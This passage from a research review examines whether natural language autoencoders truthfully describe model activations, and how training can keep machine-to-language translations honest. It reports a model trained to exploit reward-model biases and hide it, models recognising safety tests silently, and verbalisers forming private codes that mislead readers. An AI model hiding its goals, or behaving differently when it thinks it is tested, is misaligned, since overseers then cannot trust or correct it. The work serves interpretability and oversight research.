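If the reconstruction error forced descriptions to be true, it shouldn't matter much whether the verbaliser started with true or false ones. Lek and colleagues cite a replication from the summer of 2026 that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For the starting descriptions of another, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write nonsense that was related to those features but entirely false.

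Claude mostly followed its instructions. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop used silk, glue, scissors and plastic, but it correctly identified the final word.

After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each one made about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right. The replication uses "plausible" instead of "true" for these judgements, because nobody knows what the activations contain.

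| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two NLAs but left a roughly tenfold difference in plausibility. It made the false descriptions slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible. A user who compared only the final reconstruction scores would see hardly any difference between the NLAs.

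The training did remove useless text. In another run, the researchers made all of Claude's summaries end with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to write this too, but dropped it within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), so a sentence that was the same every time took up space that could have held information useful to the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the input don't have this disadvantage.

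The researchers offer two explanations for how the reconstruction can be good when nearly all the claims are wrong. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's quality. The last paragraph of a description usually quotes the text's final token, and Claude got this right even when told to lie. The online post *some observations about nla explanations* had already suggested that the last paragraph mattered most because it discusses the final token. In earlier tests, deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting both of the others made little difference. In a quick side experiment for the replication, an NLA that started from last paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

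The second explanation is that the claims are false in a consistent way. If Claude's false claims about cookery differ systematically from its false claims about dogs, the reconstructor can learn to tell them apart, and the claims then work as a private code.

Both could be true. The side experiment favours the first, because it leaves little for the other paragraphs to explain, but it was a single hurried run. A better test would be to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's text. It should do nearly as well as the old one if the few true words carried the information, and much worse if a private code did.

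The replication used one small, rather old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Its percentages also depend heavily on the judge. If most descriptions quote the last token correctly, as the published examples do, a judge that credited this should have found more than 0.7% of claims plausible. The judge used here probably gave no credit when the rest of the sentence was wrong. The Opus 4.6 NLA does much better on plausibility despite explaining less of the variance (0.61 against 0.70). Qwen's low percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to larger models, but the comparison is further evidence that the reconstruction score is a poor indicator of whether descriptions are true.

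### Claims that the reconstruction ignores

Deleting a false claim can hurt the reconstruction because it also removes a hint about the theme. Replacing the claim with another on the same theme avoids this. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims and replaced each, one at a time, with a false alternative, such as a different name or date. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if changing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold.

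The score in this study is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. The unchanged descriptions scored 0.84. With a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the specific claims were grounded, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the reconstructor misses some claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. This correction is crude, since detection rates may differ between topics and specific claims, but it suggests that the share is still small.

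An ungrounded claim may still be true, as when the description correctly names a city but the reconstructor ignores the name. The audit shows that the score gives almost no evidence of whether such a claim is true, because the score would have been nearly the same if the description had named another city.

Dingeto also altered whole descriptions. Paraphrasing them preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words left only 4%, so the reconstructor evidently depends on the general meaning. Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto fitted simple linear decoders, called probes, to see what they could recover from the activations. After correction for guessing, the probes were right about specific facts only 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general topic. A verbaliser should omit details it can't find in the activation, but the reconstruction score provides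 little incentive for this.

Denamganaï reached a similar result by using the reconstructor to choose between two descriptions, selecting the one that rebuilt the activation more accurately. For activations from 40 conversations, this method selected the NLA's own description over each of eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one, the method selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

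The second result is hard to interpret, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's description is true. If the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims, so a score close to 50% would be unsurprising. Either way, an NLA can look perfect if its developers test only whether each description fits its own activation better than an unrelated one.

### Private codes in a model with known contents

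To find out whether an NLA can develop a private code, a researcher has to know what the activations contain, so Dingeto trained very small language models on stories generated from templates. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain those last two.

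In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. The description still scored 0.94. The table shows what happened to the score when Dingeto replaced each word with another of the same kind.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Fall in score when replaced |
|---|---|---|
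| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and barely used the only true one. "Paint" mattered most, although the activation contained nothing about painting. The verbaliser apparently used the word to encode something else, just as the translation models in an earlier experiment used "punk" for "child".

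Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, on these stories and on a second set about a marketplace. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's outputs. Where codes had formed, 53% to 89% of the words had been grounded for the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% for the independent one. True words that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at the task.

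Nobody has found such codes in the released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions from the Claude NLAs, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and these changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse. In Denamganaï's test on a released NLA, a rewrite by an uninvolved model moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in another activation's description would.

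These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but the story code might well have passed them. If "carrying a mirror" were paraphrased as "holding a looking glass", a reconstructor that reads for meaning could still take it as a sign of the compass. Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA provides better evidence, because changing a specific claim hardly ever affected the score. A code made of false specific claims, like the one in the stories, would work only if the reconstructor depended on those claims.

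The stories may also have encouraged codes. Every description had to fill five slots, two of them with facts that the activation couldn't contain, so the verbaliser could use the words in those two slots to carry other information. Descriptions of ordinary text have no required slots. But the experiment used the same kind of reconstruction reward and warm start as ordinary NLAs, and false words that carried information appeared every time.

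### Training the model instead of its reader

Dingeto tried two remedies that didn't work. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims changed how it divided its sentences, which raised the reward without making more claims grounded. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions removed information that probes could previously recover.

The remedy that worked, which Dingeto calls RECAP, changes the target model in a different way. Developers first choose a set of facts. During training, simple linear predictors estimate these facts from the activation, and the target model learns both to predict text and to keep the facts easy for the predictors to recover.

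On the stories, new NLAs trained on these target models stated the chosen facts correctly nearly 100% of the time for both the original and the independent reconstructor, and none of the five runs developed a private code. The target models' error in predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. The NLAs' descriptions still included made-up activities and endings, which the activation couldn't contain, but the reconstructor didn't use them.

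Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common content words had appeared recently. Given one random text with a word and one without it, probes fitted afterwards scored the text with the word higher 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for an ordinary model. The estimated increase in the model's loss was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

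The written descriptions improved much less. About 44% of a new verbaliser's statements that a word had appeared were correct, up from 6% without RECAP. For a probe that found as many of the words, the figure was about 80%, so much of the information was in the activation but didn't reach the text. Many false words also still affected the reconstruction. The share of words that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, only a little less than the 42 points without RECAP.

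A probe can then check the verbaliser. On Pythia, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. But this works only for facts chosen before training, and an investigator often doesn't know in advance what to look for. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, the facts became harder to read within 250 steps, so developers would have to keep the predictors throughout training. A fact can also be easy to read without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

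### What supports the use of NLAs

People who use NLAs can reply that they don't need every detail to be true. An investigator mostly wants to know whether a model's activations relate to deception or to being tested, and NLAs describe themes more accurately than details.

The best practical result for NLAs comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An automated investigator had to discover the motive from odd behaviours such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations. In both cases, it had no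 access to the data that had created the motive.

This is a real gain for investigators, though success was still rare. It is weaker evidence that the NLA translated the activations accurately. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned about reward models, and it might have produced the right theme partly from that knowledge rather than from the activations. An investigator can use the clue regardless of its source, but the source matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was thinking at a particular moment.

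Evidence on test awareness addresses this question more directly. Language models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test, which can change how they behave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random positions in each response, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was test-aware in 16% of responses in a destructive-coding test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary use.

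A response counts as test-aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so invented mentions can easily inflate the measure. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no reason, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware. The low figure for ordinary use suggests that the NLA rarely invents tests there, so a higher figure in real tests is informative. But the NLA's descriptions might reflect only that the input looks like a test, whether or not the model treats it as one.

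Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's belief in two ways. First, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences could be chance. The rewriting changed the text as well as, presumably, the belief, so this result doesn't settle the question. Second, they used a vector that represented being in a test. The measure rose when they added this vector to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it, in all six tests they tried. This is better evidence that the NLA responds to what is in the activation.

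The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, it flagged fewer responses as test-aware than the number in which the model openly stated that awareness. Even descriptions of positions right next to such a statement didn't mention the awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests or conditions, and don't take 20% to mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

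Editing the descriptions provides another kind of evidence. In the carrot couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to build a vector from each version. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation, the model ended the couplet with a mouse or a house about half the time. The theme in the description therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's choice, even though the description also included the invented white jacket.

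The descriptions are safest to use when someone can check the theme by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched, and in one case before the user had written anything that pointed to Russian. The researchers suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such pairs when they searched the data.

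## Which changes to training keep a translation truthful?

A translator trained only on outcomes can drop details, exaggerate, or develop a private code with its listener. Researchers have tried to prevent this with additions to the training, but each one catches only some errors, and the most thorough one needs data that investigators often lack.

### More tasks

Adding a second task to training helps if the false translation leads to the wrong action in that task. In the game with three shapes, calling the hexagon "few" scores better than the truth when the levers sort by size, but worse when they sort by number of sides. If training mixes the two tasks, the truthful translator scores higher on average when more than a third of the rounds are about sides.

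Jacob and colleagues prove a stronger result for the game in which an instructor tells an executor which button to push. A pair trained on that game alone can learn to use "push red" to mean "push blue". The researchers therefore add a second game with the colours reversed, where the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each game has its own instructor, but both games use the same executor.

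Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let $b$ be the probability that the executor does what the words say. Training changes them at these rates, up to a common factor:

$$a_1:\; b - \tfrac12 \qquad a_2:\; -\left(b - \tfrac12\right) \qquad b:\; a_1 - a_2$$

When all three agents use ordinary English, $a_1$ is 1, $a_2$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. Suppose both instructors start at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7, which would make a single pair drift. Because $b$ is above 0.5, $a_1$ rises and $a_2$ falls. This makes $a_1 - a_2$ positive, so $b$ rises too, and all three agents end up using ordinary English.

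This works because the instructors start as copies of each other and the games call for opposite commands, so a habit that produces wrong commands in one game produces right ones in the other. The two effects on the executor cancel at first, so its own knowledge of English decides the outcome. If the instructors instead start at 0.2 and 0.8, both mostly send the wrong command, the effects don't cancel, and an executor that starts at 0.7 still drifts. The executor must also start above 0.5, or all three agents settle on the swapped meanings.

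Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a computer game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. The instructor network picks one of the 500 sentences people wrote most often while playing, such as "attack with dragon", and the executor network turns it into orders for every unit. Both first learned to imitate people from 5,392 recorded games, then trained together on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The sentences stay grammatical because the instructor can't write its own, but their meanings can drift.

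To create new tasks, the researchers changed how much damage each kind of unit does to the others. One executor trained with one instructor under the original rules. Another trained with three instructors, each playing under different rules. The researchers then paired both executors with instructors they had never met. These are the percentages of games won:

| Unfamiliar instructor | One task, 15,000 games | One task, 45,000 games | Three tasks, 45,000 games in total |
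|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor with three tasks won more often with every unfamiliar instructor. But most of its lead over the executor in the first column disappears once the single-task executor has played as many games, leaving 1.5 to 4.2 points. Each figure comes from 2,000 games, so a difference of 1.5 points could be chance, though the two largest differences are about three standard errors. The executor with three tasks also had three instructors, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of varied tasks from that of varied partners.

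In a more direct test, the researchers instructed each executor to build or train a named unit and recorded which unit it chose. For every pair of different units, they calculated how often an instruction naming one led the executor to choose the other. These probabilities added up to 2.98 for the executor with one task and 1.98 for the one with three.

The totals are not error rates, but if they cover the six units that the paper mentions, the executor built the wrong unit about half the time without multitask training and about a third of the time with it. The paper gives no total for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may come from the imitation stage.

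An executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen tends to do better, because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. Jacob and colleagues suspect that this is why "swordman" drifted more than other names. A new set of rules discourages the mistake only if it makes spearmen the worse choice. A translation can still lose any distinction that none of the tasks uses, however many tasks the developers add.

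With their own instructors, the multitask executors did about as well as single-task ones or better. Their win rate was 10.8 points higher under the original rules, and between 2.8 points lower and 4.0 points higher under three other sets of rules. More tasks therefore led to little loss of reward in this game, but they required playing extra games.

### A reward for informativeness

Adding a task for every detail would take forever. Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), instead reward the agents directly for messages from which the speaker's observation can be recovered. They train the speaker, the listener and a third network, the decoder, to maximise

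$$\lambda_U\, \mathbb{E}[U(x, u)] \;-\; \lambda_I\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(m \,\|\, \hat m)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(x; z).$$

The first term is the outcome score, where $U(x, u)$ is the reward for action $u$ in state $x$. In the second term, $m$ is the speaker's belief about the state, which may be uncertain because the speaker's view is noisy, and $\hat m$ is the belief that the decoder reconstructs from the message $z$. The third term penalizes complexity, measured as the bits of information the message carries about the state. The three $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts.

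Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, explain the difference between the first two terms, utility and informativeness, with the example of a passenger who helps an inattentive driver go straight. The passenger sees the steering wheel's angle and has only two words. If only the driving matters, the best code uses one word for "straight" and the other for "veering". If only informativeness matters, the words should split the circle of angles into halves, which could also help with a task such as turning left or right.

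Suppose all angles are equally likely and a tenth of them count as straight. The driving code then conveys 0.47 bits, while the code with equal halves conveys 1 bit. As the range that counts as straight narrows, the driving code conveys less but still earns the full reward.

The 2022 paper tested the objective on a game in which a speaker names a colour and a listener picks it from two. The researchers measured the dissimilarity between the agents' codes and the colour words of 110 human languages. On average, a human language was 0.16 from the nearest code of agents trained on all three terms, and 0.42 from the nearest code of agents trained on reward alone.

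The difference is large, but the researchers removed the informativeness and complexity terms together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. The agents with all three terms also had an advantage because the researchers gradually raised the complexity penalty during their training, which produced a range of codes, from detailed to simple, for the human languages to match.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also translated between agents' messages and English. The agents played a similar game with photographs, each named by about 36 people. The researchers fitted a linear map between the agents' message vectors and a standard set of word vectors, in which words with similar uses lie close together. A simulated English speaker then named the target photograph, the map converted the name into an agent's message, and the listener chose a photograph.

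Success rose as the agents' messages became more informative, but levelled off once they were about as informative as the English names. A listener's ability to tell two ducks apart doesn't help when the speaker only says "bird". In a second test, the researchers checked whether photographs with similar messages also had similar English names. The match was best when the messages and names were about equally informative, and got worse as the messages became more detailed. Developers who want translatable messages should therefore not make them as informative as possible.

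When their messages were more informative, the agents also did better on kinds of object they had not seen in training, so more informative messages give some protection against a change of task.

The decoder learns together with the speaker, so a message can be perfectly informative for the decoder while misleading everyone else. Training also replaces the KL divergence with the squared error of the reconstructed state, which is easier to compute. As with the activation that could point in four directions, squared error doesn't reward information that leaves the average unchanged. The translation test covered only translation from English into vectors, so it doesn't show what a person would believe after reading the agents' messages in English.

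### Anchors to ordinary language

Developers often start with a model that already writes good English and penalise it for changing. A common penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the new model's distribution over texts to the starting model's. If the starting model produces text $t$ with probability $p_0(t)$ and the text earns a reward of $r(t)$, the model with the best total score produces it with probability proportional to

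$$p_0(t)\, e^{r(t)/\beta}.$$

Two texts with the same reward therefore keep their initial relative frequency. In the earlier game with eight shapes, the translator, given the message for a large hexagon, started with a probability of 0.3 for "a large triangle" and 0.2 for "a large hexagon". Both earn the full reward, so the ratio stays at three to two for any $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the translator ends up writing the false text 33% of the time and the true one 22%. It almost stops writing "a small hexagon", which earns nothing.

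The penalty preserves whatever accuracy the starting model had on details the task ignores, but adds none. It works well for translation between human languages, where the starting model has learned from accurate examples, but such examples usually don't exist for machine messages. NLA training normally includes such a penalty, and the NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions still ended with almost no plausible claims.

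Seeded iterated learning anchors a model without using any more human text after the start. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* describes the following cycle, which begins with a "student" model that has learned ordinary language:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with its partner on task reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations.
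4. Train the student to imitate these messages, but only for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to it, then start again.

A network learns regular patterns faster than exceptions. Because the student imitates the teacher only briefly, it learns how the teacher generally writes and misses many of the quirks the teacher has just developed. In most cycles, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

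Researchers tested seeded iterated learning on the caption translation game from Lee and colleagues. Ordinary joint training raised the German BLEU score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

The English improved only in fluency. Its log probability under a language model improved by 11%, but a separate model was no better at using it to pick the described photograph out of 20 than it had been with the English from before the training. This was still better than ordinary joint training, which made the photographs harder to pick out. Like the KL penalty, the method preserved existing meaning but didn't correct earlier mistakes. Some sentences were still wrong about the scene, and rare words still drifted. When the researchers went back to ordinary training, the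 English score fell sharply, so developers would have to keep using the method.

A simpler method mixes practice on human translations into the reward training. The English still drifted when this practice had a small weight. With the largest weight, the English score ended 1.2 points higher than with seeded iterated learning, but the German score ended 3.6 points lower. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, report that the mixed training can also collapse late in training, while models trained with seeded iterated learning assign a lower probability to human text. They combine the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

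All these anchors compare text with other text, but an anchor can also tie words to the things they describe, as visual grounding did in the caption experiment. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), agents learning to communicate about pictures also had to learn the conventional names of the objects in them. They still reached full success at the communication game, and many of their symbols came to match the names.

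*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to produce and interpret human-language descriptions of their observations, and reported that they worked better with new partners. Such training can correct a false word, but only for things the labels or descriptions cover.

### Fresh and varied listeners

A private code works because both partners have learned it, so developers can make such codes less useful by regularly replacing the listener with a new one that understands ordinary English.

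The learning rules for the button game show roughly how many fresh listeners this takes. Suppose the instructor sometimes plays with its usual executor and sometimes with a fresh one that always does what the words say. For the pair that starts with the instructor at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7, the swap is prevented if more than a sixth of the rounds use fresh executors. Undoing a swap that has already happened takes more, because when the usual executor always does the opposite of what the words say, the instructor returns to ordinary English only if more than half of its rounds are with fresh executors.

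These listeners have to know English before they join the training. In the experiment with red and green states, three agents that all interacted came to share one code, but nothing connected that code to any human language. A large population that trains together can also drift from English as a group.

Fresh listeners also can't correct a false translation that leads ordinary readers to the right action. In the game with three shapes, a fresh listener who takes "few" literally still pulls the right lever for the hexagon, so training rewards the false translation. Fresh listeners don't correct a coarse summary either, because everybody understands "a large one".

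Little direct evidence shows whether varying the listener during training keeps translations truthful. Training speakers with a fixed listener mostly made them easier for people to understand, but a speaker can learn to exploit a fixed listener's weaknesses. The strategy game varied partners and tasks together, so its results don't isolate the effect of varying partners. The independent reconstructors that exposed private codes in NLAs were used only as a test after training, although developers could in principle use a supply of them during training.

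### A belief term for an ordinary reader

The most direct addition to the reward is a penalty for giving an ordinary reader the wrong belief. With $P$ for the belief that the original message supports, $Q$ for the belief of someone who reads the translation as plain English, and $\delta$ for the total variation distance between them, the translator maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\delta(P, Q)].$$

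In the game with three shapes, $\delta$ is 0 when "few" describes the few-sided shape, 1/2 whenever the translator says "many", and 1 when "few" describes the hexagon. Averaging over the three shapes gives:

| Translation of the hexagon | Outcome score | Average distance | $J$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ | $J$ with $\lambda = 1$ | $J$ with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many" (true) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
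| "Few" (false) | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The preferred translation changes from the false one to the truthful one as $\lambda$ rises past 1. Below that weight, the false translation's extra reward outweighs the penalty for the false belief, so adding a small belief term may not remove the falsehood.

The weight $\lambda$ needed to favour the truthful translation depends on what the listener does when it is undecided, because that changes how much reward the false translation adds. If an undecided listener always pulls "small" on hearing "many", $\lambda$ must be above 2. If it always pulls "large", any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

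With KL divergence instead of $\delta$, the penalty for "few" would be infinite, so any positive weight would be enough to change the preference. In practice, a fitted model would assign a tiny probability to people calling a hexagon "few", and the result would depend on that estimate. The preference would change at a weight of about 0.08 if the probability were one in a thousand, and about 0.04 if it were one in a million. A bounded distance avoids this dependence on estimates for descriptions that people almost never use.

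The belief term also counters the incentive to omit information. In the game with eight shapes, a penalty of 0.01 per word made "large" score 0.02 better than "a large hexagon". "Large" leaves four possible shapes, so its distance from the original message is 3/4. Giving the belief term a weight of more than 0.027 is enough to make the full description score better.

The term's effect depends on whose belief it measures. If $Q$ is the belief of a listener who has learned the false translator's private code, the average distance is 1/3, the same as for the truthful translator and its listener. The false translator's outcome score is 1 and the truthful one's is still 2/3, so the false translator scores higher overall at every weight. If $Q$ is an English reader's belief, the false translator's average distance is 1/2, and the truthful translator scores higher overall when the weight is above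 2.

The informativeness term used by Tucker and colleagues has the same weakness, because its decoder learns alongside the speaker. The belief-matching translator that Andreas and colleagues built uses no outcome score.

Computing this term requires the speaker's true states and a good model of how people use words in each of them. Training pushes the translator towards any text that this model scores well, including texts where the model is wrong about how people would use the words. The list of states also has to contain everything the reader might need to know, such as what a driver will do next. Nobody has a complete record of the states for a language model's activations, but training the target model to keep chosen facts readable provides a partial one.

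The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Error it catches | Error it misses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | False content that leads to a wrong action in one of the tasks | Mistakes that pay in every task, and lost details that no task uses | Several tasks that call for different actions in the same state |
| Reward for informativeness | Coarse summaries | Private codes that the decoder has learned | The speaker's observations during training |
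| KL penalty or seeded iterated learning | Garbled text, and loss of meaning that the starting model had | Errors already present in the starting model | A model that starts with accurate, ordinary language |
| Labels or pictures | False words for the things they show | False claims about anything else | Labelled observations or matching pictures |
| Fresh listeners | Private codes and incidental cues | Coarse summaries, and falsehoods that lead ordinary readers to the right action | A supply of listeners that already understand the language |
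| Belief term for an ordinary reader | False content, coarse summaries and private codes, if the weight is high enough | Errors about anything missing from the list of states, and texts that the model of the reader misinterprets | The speaker's true states and examples of how people describe them |
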